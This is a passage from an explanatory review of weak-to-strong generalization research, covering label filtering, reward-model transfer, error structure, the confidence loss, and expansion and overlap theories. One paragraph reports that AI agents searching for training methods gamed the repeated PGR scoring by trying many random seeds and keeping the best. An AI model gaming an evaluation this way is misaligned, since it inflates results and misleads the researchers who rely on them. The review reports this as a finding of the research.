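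### Keeping only the labels that are probably right

Uzunoğlu and colleagues mainly propose filtering the weak labels, which was not done for the naive results above. A small network uses the supervisor's internal activations to estimate the probability that each weak label is correct, and the student trains only on the labels with the highest estimates. The network must be trained on correct labels, but these can come from another dataset of the same kind. For question answering, they trained it on MMLU and then used it to score labels for five other benchmarks.

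| Task | Student | Naive | Filtered | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | OLMo2-13B | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-1.7B supervisor | Qwen3-8B | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess | OLMo2-13B | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Chess | Qwen3-14B | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

Filtering removes nearly all of the shortfall on question answering. On chess, it takes the largest Qwen3 student past its ceiling but leaves the OLMo2 student 13 points below its own. The two model families still differ on chess even with better labels, although filtering works well on average.

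A student can beat a ceiling trained on correct answers because the two train on different examples, and the filter favors easier puzzles. Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested this by keeping the filtered puzzles but replacing the weak labels with the official answers. The Qwen3-14B student then scored 43.6%, against 39.9% with official answers to randomly chosen puzzles. So the choice of puzzles mattered more than the few labels that changed. Difficulty explained only part of the effect. When they instead chose random puzzles with the filter's mix of difficulty ratings, the two smaller students each improved over naive training by 2.7 points, but the 8B and 14B students got slightly worse.

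Another way to use a weak supervisor is to train a chain of students, in which each student labels data for the next larger one, starting from Qwen3-0.6B. For the final 14B student, the chain raised the naive chess score only from 38.1% to 39.1%. With filtering at each step, the score rose from 44.1% to 48.2%. A chain seems to help mainly when something keeps errors from passing from one student to the next.

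### Reward modeling with public preference data

The poor reward modeling result from 2023 does not hold in general. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* used three public datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, with soft labels and the same kind of score-difference model as OpenAI's. The gains and gaps below are in percentage points, for naive students tested on held-out examples from the dataset they trained on.

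| Dataset | Llama gain | Llama gap | Llama PGR | Qwen3 gain | Qwen3 gap | Qwen3 PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 4.91 | 3.36 | 146% | 0.82 | 0.08 | About 1,000% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 3.09 | 2.52 | 123% | 1.48 | 0.92 | 161% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 3.13 | 3.17 | 99% | 0.45 | 0.26 | 173% |
| UltraFeedback | 1.74 | 2.37 | 73% | −0.41 | 0.46 | −89% |
| HelpSteer3 | 1.71 | 5.31 | 32% | −3.06 | 3.49 | −88% |
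| RAIL | 1.03 | 1.85 | 56% | −0.51 | 2.67 | −19% |

Most of the individual PGRs are unreliable because the accuracies varied by up to about 0.8 points between random seeds, and several gaps are smaller than that. Dividing the average gain by the average gap gives steadier figures. The Llama students gained an average of 2.6 points out of an available 3.1, or 84%. This is far above the 10% from 2023, and too large for variation between seeds to explain. The Qwen3 students lost an average of 0.2 points when they could have gained 1.3.

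Earlier training is a more likely explanation for the Llama success than the small difference in size between the models. The student has only about eight times as many parameters as its supervisor, but in OpenAI's 2023 experiments PGR almost never exceeded 20%, even for pairs close in size. Both Llama models were "Instruct" versions, which Meta had already trained to behave as assistants, so they may have already learned something about what makes a good reply. OpenAI started from pretrained models without that step. The data also differed, and nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the experiment on the ChatGPT comparisons because they are private.

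The gain depends on the dataset more consistently than the overall averages suggest. PKU-SafeRLHF, Anthropic Harmless and Anthropic Helpful gave the three largest absolute gains in both model families. If the ordering were random, two families would share the same top three of six datasets only one time in 20. This is one of the few signs that something about a preference dataset itself affects the gain, though the evidence isn't overwhelming. Small denominators can't explain the pattern, because it appears in the absolute gains. The number of examples isn't an obvious explanation either, since UltraFeedback provided more student training pairs than two of the three.

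A student can beat its supervisor without assistant training. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained linear probes on hundreds of copies of two strong models, Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B, saved at successive points in pretraining. The supervisors were much smaller models, such as Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B. On helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, students built on the earliest copies did no better than the supervisor. Students built on later copies overtook it, after which accuracy fluctuated without improving much further.

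This result concerns the sign of the gain, not the share of the gap recovered, and the sign was usually positive in OpenAI's reward modeling too. Yao and colleagues add a comparison in which the amount of pretraining varies while the task, the labels and the size of the student stay fixed. A model with too little pretraining showed no gain on the same tasks where it succeeded after more pretraining, so a low gain on preferences need not be a permanent property of preference data.

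### Testing on data unlike the training data

A student that does well on its training dataset may do much worse on another dataset on the same subject. The Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 75.7% on that dataset but 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful, barely better than guessing. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* treats such drops as evidence that students appear successful while learning preferences that don't transfer.

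The full figures support a milder conclusion, since the naive student still beat its supervisor in 22 of the 24 combinations of models, training dataset and new test dataset. Its average gain was 2.4 points on new datasets, compared with 1.2 points on the original ones, so the supervisor evidently lost more from the change than the student did. PGR computed from the averages was 68% on new data and 54% on the original data, measured against a strong model trained on correct labels from the original dataset.

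Weak labels also account for only a small part of the drop. On new datasets, naive students were on average 6.4 points below a strong model trained on correct labels from the new dataset. Models trained on correct labels from the original dataset were still 5.2 points below it, so weak supervision accounts for about 1.2 points. Most of the drop comes from transferring preferences from one dataset to another. The datasets differ in prompts, reply length and labeling rules all at once, so the experiment can't show which of these causes the drop.

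The same paper proposes a method called ANCHOR, which penalizes large changes in the student's internal activations from their pretrained values. ANCHOR reduced the part of the drop due to weak supervision from about 1.2 points to 0.2, and it turned the Qwen3 student's 3.1-point loss on HelpSteer3 into a 0.3-point gain. So at least some of the failures on preferences come from how naive fine-tuning alters the student, rather than from a lack of usable information in the weak labels. ANCHOR did not help everywhere. On Anthropic Helpful, the Qwen3 student trained on HelpSteer3 with ANCHOR scored 2.6 points below its supervisor, but even the strong model trained on correct labels scored 1.0 point below the supervisor there.

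The image results are less encouraging. Naive students did worse than their supervisors on more than half of the photo corruptions in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, but in only one of the 24 preference transfers, where the gap was 0.04 points.

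## Experiments that change the labels or the training

In their 2023 study, Burns and colleagues also ran many experiments, most of them described in the appendices, that kept the task fixed and changed one suspected cause of the gains. They varied which labels were wrong, which examples they trained the student on and how they trained it. Some of these changes affected PGR by more than it differs between language tasks and reward modeling.

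### Errors the student can copy

The most controlled experiment uses linear probes on SciQ, a set of science questions. Burns and colleagues recorded a medium-sized model's representation of each question and trained probes on the first $k$ numbers of it, for different values of $k$. A student probe that uses all the numbers can reproduce any smaller supervisor exactly, including all its errors, by giving the extra numbers zero weight. The supervisors trained on 10,000 questions and gave hard labels to another 13,000.

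The researchers then compared three sources of wrong labels:

| Source of the wrong labels | Result for the student |
|---|---|
| A smaller probe | Little improvement on the supervisor |
| Random flips of the correct labels, at the same accuracy | Much more accurate than the labels |
| A probe using 300 numbers, plus random flips | About as accurate as the 300-number probe without the flips |

A short calculation explains all three results. Let $s(x)$ be the label for question $x$ before any random flips, and let $e$ be the probability of a flip. Then

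$$P(\text{recorded label} = s(x)) = 1-e.$$

If $e$ is below one half, most of the labels on questions similar to $x$ match $s$, so a student that trains on enough of them learns $s$. If the only errors are random flips, $s$ is the correct answer, but if the labels come from a smaller probe, $s$ is that probe's answer, including its mistakes, and more data only helps the student copy it more exactly.

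In the mixed case, a student can achieve a respectable PGR without correcting any of the supervisor's systematic errors. Suppose a supervisor is right 80% of the time and a fifth of its labels are then flipped at random. Label accuracy falls to $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68\%$. A student that removes the noise returns to 80% accuracy but still makes all the mistakes that the supervisor made before the flips. If the ceiling is 90%, the student's PGR measured from the noisy labels is 12/22, or 55%.

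Burns and colleagues also added random noise to real weak labels. The students copied these labels less well, especially early in training, but did not end up more accurate. This fits the calculation, because random flips don't remove the systematic errors already in the labels.

The amount of weakly labeled data also matters, even with the same supervisor. In an experiment on artificial data in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a student trained on 75 weakly labeled examples fitted them perfectly and did about as well as its supervisor on new examples. With 2,000 examples, the student beat its supervisor. With 20,000, it beat its supervisor early in training but lost accuracy later.

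### Six kinds of error at the same accuracy

On real language tasks, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned students on six sets of labels for each dataset. Every set had the same share of wrong labels as the real weak supervisor's, but the errors fell on different examples:

- the examples that the weak supervisor got wrong
- random examples
- the longest prompts
- the shortest prompts
- the examples on which the strong ceiling model was least confident
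- the examples on which the strong ceiling model was most confidently correct

PGR varied widely between these sets, even within a single dataset, so label accuracy alone cannot predict the gain. With a real weak supervisor, students often improved at first and later began to learn its mistakes. They learned the errors on the longest prompts much faster, presumably because length is easy to detect. With random errors, they often kept improving throughout training.

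The comparison between the real supervisor and the five artificial sets is harder to interpret than comparisons among the artificial sets, because the label type probably changed along with the pattern of errors. The real supervisor gave soft labels, whereas flipping correct answers produces hard ones.

Li and Cai (2026) give a small mathematical example of the same effect in *Accuracy Is Not Value*. Supervisors with an average squared error of 5 leave the student with an error of either 3 or 6, depending on which of the supervisors' errors the student can represent.

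Random errors aren't always the least harmful kind, though. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) uses three sets of medical images to compare them with the errors of BiomedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text. The researchers flipped correct labels at random to match BiomedCLIP's error rate on each set.

| Images | Classes | Wrong labels | Students trained on BiomedCLIP's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
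| PCAM (tissue samples) | 2 | 27.2% | Worse than with random errors |
| ISIC 2019 (skin lesions) | 8 | 20.5% | Worse than with random errors |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 (chest X-rays) | 15 | 28.3% | Better than with random errors |

On the tissue and skin images, students trained on labels with BiomedCLIP's errors scored 0.08 to 0.20 lower in AUC than students trained on labels with random errors. On the chest X-rays, they scored 0.027 to 0.044 higher. One possible reason is that a model's wrong answer can still be informative when there are many classes. The model may confuse two similar conditions, while a random flip can point to any condition. The X-ray students also had only 5,000 weakly labeled images for 15 classes, which may be too few to average out random errors.

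This complicates the comparison between chess and yes-or-no tasks. The student learns almost nothing from a random wrong move, but a weak player's wrong move may still be reasonable. Systematic errors could therefore do less damage in chess than the SciQ experiment suggests. This is speculative, because the medical study didn't involve chess or use language models as students.

### Stating the weak label in the prompt

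Burns and colleagues also made the weak supervisor as easy as possible to copy. They added its answer to every prompt, in wording such as "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?" The student could then match its supervisor perfectly by repeating a word from the prompt.

Once naive students had an easy way to reproduce the labels, their average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 ± 0.003. Almost the entire gain disappeared even though the supervisor's answers were no worse and the strong model presumably knew as much about the questions as before.

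This is strong evidence that some gains depend on the supervisor being hard to copy. But it is an extreme case, because the prompt gives the supervisor's answer even on the test questions. An ordinary student has to predict its supervisor's answers to questions it has never seen labeled, so this experiment shows how far copying can reduce PGR, but not how much it reduces PGR on an ordinary dataset.

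### Training only on easy examples

Burns and colleagues trained models only on easy examples with correct answers, in both language tasks and chess, to separate the effect of easy examples from that of wrong labels.

The chess training sets contained only puzzles below a maximum rating, which varied from 800 to 1300. Each set had 50,000 puzzles, except the one below 800, for which only 25,000 were available. Even the models trained on the easiest puzzles improved on their zero-shot accuracy over the whole test set. The improvement often extended to puzzles rated 1500 or higher, well above the training range, but it disappeared on puzzles rated 2000 or more, so the overall gain came from puzzles of low and medium difficulty.

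The ratings are an imperfect measure here because they describe how hard people find the whole puzzle rather than its first move. Also, some puzzles that are hard for people may be easy for a language model.

Language datasets rarely come with difficulty ratings, so the researchers rated each example by the size of the smallest model that answered it correctly, provided that every larger model did too. For instance, if the first, third and fourth models in order of size were right and the second was wrong, the example's difficulty was the third model's size. They then trained on correctly labeled examples up to different maximum difficulties, using the same number of examples each time.

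Accuracy generally rose as the training sets included harder examples, so training only on easy data lowers accuracy on language tasks too. But large models often still did well after training only on easy examples. Small models did best with a moderate limit on difficulty and got worse once the examples were too hard for them. A preliminary experiment, in which GPT-4 judged which of two questions was easier, also gave good results after training on the easiest 30% or 50%. However, GPT-4 tended to rate long questions as hard, even though their extra context may help a small model. If its ratings put many hard questions in the "easy" set, the results would look better than they should.

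Later studies disagree about how well models generalize from easy to hard examples, and *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) points out that many studies use only a rough split into "easy" and "hard". The training method may explain some of the disagreement. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) tested several methods of training on small planning problems. All except plain supervised fine-tuning improved results on larger problems, and reinforcement learning did best. The chess models in the 2023 study were trained with plain supervised fine-tuning, so another method might have helped them more on hard puzzles.

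Reinforcement learning does not reliably solve this problem, however. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) trained five models on problems from five difficulty levels and tested them on an equal mixture of all five. Models trained on the hardest levels did best overall, and those trained on easier problems did not generalize to harder ones. The student may also learn the wrong thing from easy examples. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), all the prompting and probing methods did worse when the data had a prominent feature unrelated to truth.

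Researchers can also select examples by the supervisor's confidence, since confident labels are more often correct. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. On both chess and language tasks, this helped when about 60% of the weak labels were correct, but not once accuracy reached 70% to 80%. Discarding most of the data is probably worthwhile only when the labels are very poor.

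Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested the effect of selecting confident labels on chess. With their OLMo2 supervisor, this selection added between 2.4 and 2.9 points to each student's accuracy. With the much weaker Qwen3 supervisor, the same selected labels had different effects on different students, ranging from a gain of 9.9 points for the 4B student to a loss of 0.6 points for the 14B student.

### Intermediate supervisors

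In the 2023 study, PGR on chess was high when the supervisor and student were close in size and low when they were far apart. Burns and colleagues therefore tried *bootstrapping*, in which the weak supervisor labels puzzles for a slightly larger model, and that model labels new puzzles for a still larger one. They used two intermediate models before the final student, with 50,000 new puzzles at each step.

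Bootstrapping raised PGR, especially for the largest students, and accuracy kept rising with student size instead of leveling off. But in preliminary tests, the method produced only small improvements on language tasks and none on reward modeling. The researchers had some reason to expect this, because PGR on those tasks did not fall as the gap between the models grew, so dividing the gap into smaller steps could help less.

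This is one of the few experiments that tested the same remedy on all three task families. It suggests that PGR is low on reward modeling for a different reason than on chess at wide gaps. If the size of the gap were the main problem in both, intermediate supervisors should have helped both.

Bootstrapping has had mixed results with open models. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) reports that an intermediate supervisor improved results when Mistral-7B was the final student. In the chess chain that Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained without filtering, the 4B student gained 3.1 points over direct training, while the 8B and 14B students gained 1 point or less. Unlike in 2023, the smallest of these students benefited most. The two larger students already had a high PGR from direct training, so they had less to gain.

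Intermediate supervisors slightly reduced performance on mathematics. In *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the student writes its own solutions and the teacher provides a training signal for each token, or word fragment. Only the smallest teacher, with 0.5 billion parameters, first learned the task by reinforcement learning. The table gives each student's highest accuracy, in percent.

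| Student | Taught directly by the 0.5B model | Taught through a chain |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 61.4 | 60.4 |
| 7B | 72.7 | 70.0–71.3 |
| 14B | 77.7 | 76.8 |

The differences are small, but three chains that used a variant of the method also ended with lower scores than direct training. The 1.5B model in the chain scored 53.0%, compared with 39.8% for the original 0.5B model, but the 3B student it taught did slightly worse than the one the 0.5B model taught directly. Directly taught students also kept improving with size, so the problem that bootstrapping solved on chess in 2023 may not have arisen here.

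### Preparing the student before weak supervision

For reward modeling, Burns and colleagues added a step called *generative fine-tuning*. Before showing the student any weak labels, they trained it to predict the text of the conversations in the preference data, including both preferred and rejected replies, without indicating which was which. They wanted to make the relevant ideas more prominent in the student's representations, as training a model on reviews can make sentiment more prominent.

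The extra training step raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points. The ceiling model also had this step, so the improvement did not come just from comparing a better student with an old ceiling. PGR also rose when the weak supervisors had the extra training. However, people or stronger models had written some of the replies, so the student could have learned something about good replies from the text itself, although it never received the preference labels.

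Generative fine-tuning and early stopping together brought PGR on reward modeling to about 30–40%, close to the results for language tasks and chess. But the correct labels were used to choose the best stopping point, and doing the same for language tasks would have raised their results too, so the comparison makes reward modeling look better than it should.

Fine-tuning on weak labels can make the right answers easier to read from a model's representations, even when the model's own answers do not fully reflect this. On a subset of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned the strong model on weak labels, then trained a linear probe on its new representations with correct labels. The probe was 78% accurate on average, more than halfway from the 72% ceiling for ordinary probes to the 82% ceiling for full fine-tuning. It was also noticeably more accurate than the naive student itself.

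Imitating a weak supervisor can also do serious damage. In the mathematics experiments in *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation*, some students first trained for one pass on solutions written by the 0.5B teacher. This brought all of them down to about the teacher's own score and took 32 points off the 14B model's starting accuracy. Later training on their own solutions didn't make up the loss:

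| Student | Points lost by first imitating the 0.5B teacher |
|---|---|
| 3B | 6.6 |
| 7B | 15.7 |
| 14B | 19.4 |

Students that trained only on the teacher's solutions did worse still. With the 0.5B teacher and the 14B student, they finished 28.4 points below students trained on their own solutions. When the teacher and student started from the same base model, the difference was less than one point. The training method therefore mattered most when the gap between the models was wide, and naive fine-tuning on chess in 2023 also did badly when the gap was wide. A written solution gives the student far more of the teacher's behavior to copy than a yes-or-no label does, so losses on the language benchmarks may not be this large.

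### Letting the student disagree

The auxiliary confidence loss changes the training target itself, by rewarding the student for standing by its own answers. Burns and colleagues define it as

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f(x), f_w(x)) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f(x), \hat{f}_t(x)).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the student's prediction, $f_w(x)$ is the weak label, and $\hat{f}_t(x)$ is the student's prediction converted to yes or no using the threshold $t$. CE is cross-entropy, the ordinary loss. The weight $\alpha$ starts at 0, so the student at first learns only from the weak labels. Over the first fifth of training, $\alpha$ rises to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The threshold is set so that half of the examples in each batch become "yes", which relies on knowing that the two answers are equally common.

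With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, without any change to the models, tasks or weak labels. Students agreed with their supervisors less often, mainly because they copied fewer mistakes. But smaller students did slightly worse with it than with naive fine-tuning, and EleutherAI later found no significant average benefit from a similar loss on open models. When the prompt stated the weak label, PGR with the confidence loss averaged only 0.046 ± 0.108, although it was clearly positive on several tasks.

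Burns and colleagues tried other ways to stop students from copying errors, but stronger limits on the weights, LoRA and a loss designed for noisy labels brought no significant improvement. Making the labels harder to fit is evidently not enough. The confidence loss also trains the student to fit its own predictions, which can help only if those predictions are better than the supervisor's.

Wen and colleagues report the largest change on preference data. They had AI agents search for better training methods for one pair of models on one task, judging which of two chat replies is better. Two researchers had reached a PGR of 0.23 after seven days of tuning existing methods, and the agents reached 0.97. A low PGR on preferences can therefore be due more to the training method than to any limit of the student or the labels.

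The 0.97 probably overestimates what weak supervision alone can do. The agents could submit predictions any number of times and got a PGR score each time, so the correct labels guided their search even though they never saw them. Some agents exploited this by trying many random seeds and keeping the one that scored best. When Wen and colleagues tested one of the top methods with a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was only 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

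Two of the discovered methods were also applied to mathematics and code. One worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code, and it relied heavily on the student's zero-shot answers, which were much weaker on code. Changing the training method can therefore change which tasks have good results, as well as raising results overall.

### Whether the same causes separate the tasks

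In 2023, PGR differed by about 40 percentage points between the better language results and reward modeling. The confidence loss changed PGR by more than that on language tasks alone, and the agents' search changed it even more on preferences. Error structure and preparation therefore have large enough effects to account for the differences between tasks, but these experiments don't show how much either varies between tasks.

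Burns and colleagues found that naive students in all three families consistently showed high agreement with their supervisors. In many cases the students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some mistakes. Larger students agreed less in every family, but PGR rose with student size on language tasks, stayed about level on reward modeling and fell on chess. If copying alone determined the gain, these trends should look more alike. This argument is weaker for chess, because a student can disagree with a wrong move by choosing another wrong one.

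A matched-error experiment on reward modeling would replace the weak labels with equally accurate labels whose errors are random, and leave everything else unchanged. If PGR stayed near 10%, the pattern of the supervisor's errors could not be the main reason for the poor result. A much higher PGR would suggest that the pattern contributes, but researchers would still need to show that the supervisor's errors on reward modeling are easier to copy than those on language tasks. Burns and colleagues report their six-way comparison only for language datasets.

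## Theories about where the weak labels are wrong

Two weak supervisors with the same accuracy can produce very different students. Suppose supervisors A and B each label 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and the student answers a new question with the majority label among similar training questions.

Supervisor A makes its errors at random. The majority label across five similar questions is right 94% of the time, and across 15 it is right 99.6% of the time. With enough data, the student can approach 100% accuracy.

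Supervisor B is always wrong about one kind of question, which makes up 20% of the data, and always right about the rest. When the student gets a new question of that kind, the similar training questions all have wrong labels, so the majority label is wrong too. The student's accuracy stays near 80% however much data it has, unless something links this kind of question to correctly labeled ones.

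A real supervisor's errors usually follow a pattern, as B's do, but some of the questions it labels wrongly may closely resemble ones it labels correctly. Several theories try to specify what kind of resemblance would let the student correct those errors.

### Neighbors with correct labels

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, start from the idea that every input $x$ has a neighborhood $\mathcal{N}(x)$ of similar inputs. For text, these could be paraphrases of $x$, or everything within a certain distance of its representation. A student $f$ is *robust* at $x$ if it gives most of the neighbors the same answer as $x$. More exactly, it is $\eta$-robust if

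$$P(f(x') \neq f(x) \mid x' \in \mathcal{N}(x)) \leq \eta.$$

Their other main concept, *expansion*, describes how the correctly and wrongly labeled examples are mixed. Take all the examples with the same true answer, and call them good if the weak label is right and bad if it is wrong. The good examples expand to the bad ones at rate $c$ if

$$P(\mathcal{N}(U) \mid \text{bad}) > c \, P(U \mid \text{good})$$

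for every group $U$ of good examples that makes up more than a share $q$ of them. With $c = 0.8$, for instance, any group containing half of the good examples must have neighbors among more than 40% of the bad ones. The theorem needs this only for groups that the student could answer correctly and robustly.

Suppose a robust student answers most of the good examples correctly. It gives the same answers to their neighbors, and expansion guarantees that these include many bad examples. The student therefore answers those correctly too, even though their labels are wrong. A student that copied every wrong label would have to give different answers to close neighbors, so it would not be robust.

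Lang and colleagues turn this into an upper bound on the student's error:

$$\text{error} \leq d + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right) + \frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,\rho.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of weak labels that are wrong, $d$ is how often the student disagrees with the weak labels, and $\rho$ is the share of examples on which the student is not robust. The bound requires $\alpha$ to be below one half and $d$ and $\rho$ to be fairly small. If 20% of the weak labels are wrong and a robust student disagrees with 15% of all weak labels, its error could be as high as 35% without expansion. With $c = 0.8$, its error is at most 11%, well below the supervisor's 20%.

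They measured expansion on IMDb film reviews. The supervisor was a rule that labeled a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible", negative if less often, and gave no label if the counts were equal. The student was a linear probe on representations from SentenceBERT, a pretrained text model. The errors below are the highest from five training runs.

| True sentiment | Wrong weak labels | Measured expansion | Bound on student error | Student error |
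|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews but did slightly worse than the rule on positive ones. The bounds, which come from a slightly tighter version of the formula, separate the two cases correctly. The student also learned something about reviews that the rule had left unlabeled, where its error was 16% on negative reviews and 29% on positive ones.

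This is encouraging, but it compares two halves of one task, and the rule was wrong three times as often on the positive half, so something other than expansion may explain the difference. The bound also can't be used to predict results in advance, because calculating $\alpha$ requires correct labels and calculating $d$ requires a trained student. The measured expansion may be too high. Finding the worst group exactly is computationally infeasible, so Lang and colleagues checked only groups that came from trained students.

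Finding suitable neighbors is another obstacle. To connect a bad review to a good one, the researchers had GPT-4 rewrite a sentence to include the word that would make the rule give the right answer. They could do this because they knew exactly which words the rule used, but nobody knows what a typical neural network supervisor bases its labels on.

Expansion depends on the student as well as the task. A student that only counts words could copy the IMDb rule perfectly by giving weight to "incredible" and "horrible" and ignoring all other words. The SentenceBERT student's representation helped prevent copying because the student could not fit the rule exactly.

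*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training of Multi-head Mask-RCNN Model* (2025) applies the bound to finding cell nuclei in brain images. The observed error was 17%, within the bound of 32%, but a bound this loose would be of little use for ranking tasks whose gains differ by a few points.

### Examples with both an easy and a hard pattern

Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, propose a more specific link. They assume that the weak model can use only easy patterns, while the strong model can use easy and hard ones. In film reviews, an easy pattern might be an obvious word of praise and a hard pattern might be irony. This gives three kinds of example:

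- *easy-only* examples, which the weak supervisor labels fairly reliably
- *hard-only* examples, on which its labels are much less reliable
- *overlapping* examples, which contain both patterns

The gains come from overlapping examples, which contain both the easy and the hard pattern. The supervisor labels these correctly using the easy pattern, and the student can learn from the labels how the hard pattern relates to the answer. It can then use the hard pattern on examples where the easy one is missing.

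Suppose the supervisor guesses on hard-only questions, which make up 40% of the data, and answers the rest correctly, so its accuracy is 80%. If the other 60% are all easy-only, the student has no reliable labels for learning the hard pattern and stays near 80%. If half of those questions contain both patterns instead, 30% of the data is correctly labeled examples of the hard pattern, and the student can approach 100%.

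*Overlap density* is the share of examples that overlap. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* uses "overlap" differently, to mean the overlap between what the strong model's representation can learn and what the weak model's cannot. More of this second kind has the opposite effect, leaving the student further below the strong ceiling.

Shin and colleagues adapt the theorem of Lang and colleagues to this setting. They bound the student's error on hard-only examples, and the bound is lower when there is more expansion from correctly labeled overlapping examples to wrongly labeled hard-only ones. Overlap density does not appear in the bound, but it matters because it determines how many examples the student can learn the hard pattern from.

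The theory predicts that a student with too few overlapping examples will do worse than its supervisor. With a moderate number, it should do about as well or slightly better, and with many, it should approach the strong ceiling.

### Detecting overlap in real datasets

Real examples don't come marked as easy or hard, so Shin and colleagues estimate the categories in two steps:

1. They sort the examples by the weak model's confidence and look for the point where the scores change most. Examples below it count as hard-only.
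2. For each remaining example, they take the inner product of its representation with that of every hard-only example and keep the largest absolute value. A high score means that the example resembles at least one hard-only example. They again split the scores at the point of greatest change, and examples above it count as overlapping.

The experiments used cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the representations, instead of the inner product. The procedure doesn't need correct labels for the examples it sorts, but it will divide almost any dataset, whether or not the data consist of these three kinds.

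They applied it to 19 of EleutherAI's datasets, using the same models but with linear probes. The percentages below come from their average counts over 20 runs.

| Dataset | Task | Overlapping | Easy-only | Hard-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Polarity | Sentiment of product reviews | 77% | 15% | 8% |
| CoLA | Grammatical acceptability | 72% | 6% | 22% |
| SST-2 | Sentiment of film reviews | 63% | 20% | 18% |
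| DREAM | Questions about dialogues | 59% | 10% | 31% |
| Twitter Sentiment | Sentiment of tweets | 57% | 18% | 26% |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no reading questions | 50% | 19% | 30% |
| WiC | Word meaning in context | 49% | 15% | 37% |
| CosmosQA | Reading and common sense | 48% | 12% | 40% |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 46% | 28% | 26% |
| SciQ | Science questions | 46% | 17% | 37% |
| QuaRTz | Qualitative relationships | 42% | 36% | 22% |
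| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Human preferences between replies | 40% | 6% | 55% |
| QuAIL | Reading comprehension | 37% | 19% | 43% |
| MultiRC | Reading several sentences | 35% | 25% | 39% |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 32% | 13% | 56% |
| Social IQa | Social common sense | 32% | 20% | 48% |
| HellaSwag | Plausible continuations | 31% | 10% | 59% |
| ANLI-R2 | Whether one text follows from another | 28% | 35% | 37% |
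| PAWS | Whether two sentences are paraphrases | 13% | 36% | 51% |

For each dataset, the researchers then built training sets of equal size in which the share of overlapping examples ranged from 0 to 100%. Students generally became more accurate as the share rose, but the effect varied across datasets, and all three regimes occurred among the language datasets. In the low regime, overlapping examples were so few that a training set made up mostly of them had to be small. On PAWS, for instance, such a set contained only about 660 of the 5,000 available examples.

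A separate set of experiments used nine datasets that researchers had labeled with hand-written rules. A statistical model combined the rules into weak labels, and the student was a small neural network. As overlap increased, the student overtook the combined rules on many, but not all, of the datasets. Detected overlap ranged from 26% on CDR, a biomedical dataset, to 78% on Tennis. The estimates were unstable on some datasets, such as IMDb, where they averaged 45% with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points between runs.

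The researchers also replaced the neural network student with XGBoost, which combines decision trees. The results were noisier but followed a similar trend, even when a neural network had picked out the overlapping examples. So the detected examples are not specific to one student.

In the experiments on real data, replacing hard-only examples with overlapping ones also makes the training labels more accurate, because hard-only examples have the worst labels. A student could therefore improve just because it sees fewer wrong labels, without learning any hard pattern from the overlap. About 90% of the non-overlapping examples are hard-only on Anthropic HH-RLHF, compared with 35% on Amazon Polarity.

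In an experiment on artificial data, adding more overlapping examples improved the student mainly on hard-only test examples, as the theory requires. Adding easy-only examples did not improve it there, even though their labels were accurate, and neither did adding hard-only examples, because their labels were too noisy. Accurate labels alone were therefore not enough in this setting, but the researchers had built the easy and hard patterns into the data.

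### Choosing data with more overlap

If overlap causes the gain, researchers should collect data from sources that have a lot of it. Shin and colleagues treat this as a *bandit* problem, in which an algorithm has to find the best of several options by trying them. In each round, their algorithm takes a batch from the source $s$ with the highest value of

$$\hat{o}_s + \sqrt{\frac{2\log T}{n_s}},$$

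where $\hat{o}_s$ is the share of overlapping examples detected in the source so far, $n_s$ is the number of batches already taken from it, and $T$ is the planned number of rounds. The square root favors sources that the algorithm has rarely tried, so an unlucky batch doesn't rule out a good source.

To test it, they split each language dataset into one source with 90% overlap and another with 10%. On Amazon Polarity and DREAM, students trained on data the algorithm selected did better than students trained on data drawn at random from both sources. The researchers warn that this won't always happen, because some datasets have few overlapping examples and detection can be noisy. The same detector also created the sources and chose between them, so the test can't show whether the detector finds genuine overlap.

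When detecting overlapping examples in the artificial data, mistaking hard-only examples for overlapping ones greatly reduced the benefit of each added example. Mistaking easy-only examples for overlapping ones did little harm until about 30% of the selected examples were wrong. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) uses the bound from Lang and colleagues to argue for reducing the share of wrong labels while keeping the mix of questions similar. A filter that dropped the overlapping examples the supervisor was unsure about could raise label accuracy and still reduce the gain, because it would remove useful examples along with bad labels.

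### Fitting every wrong label and still doing well

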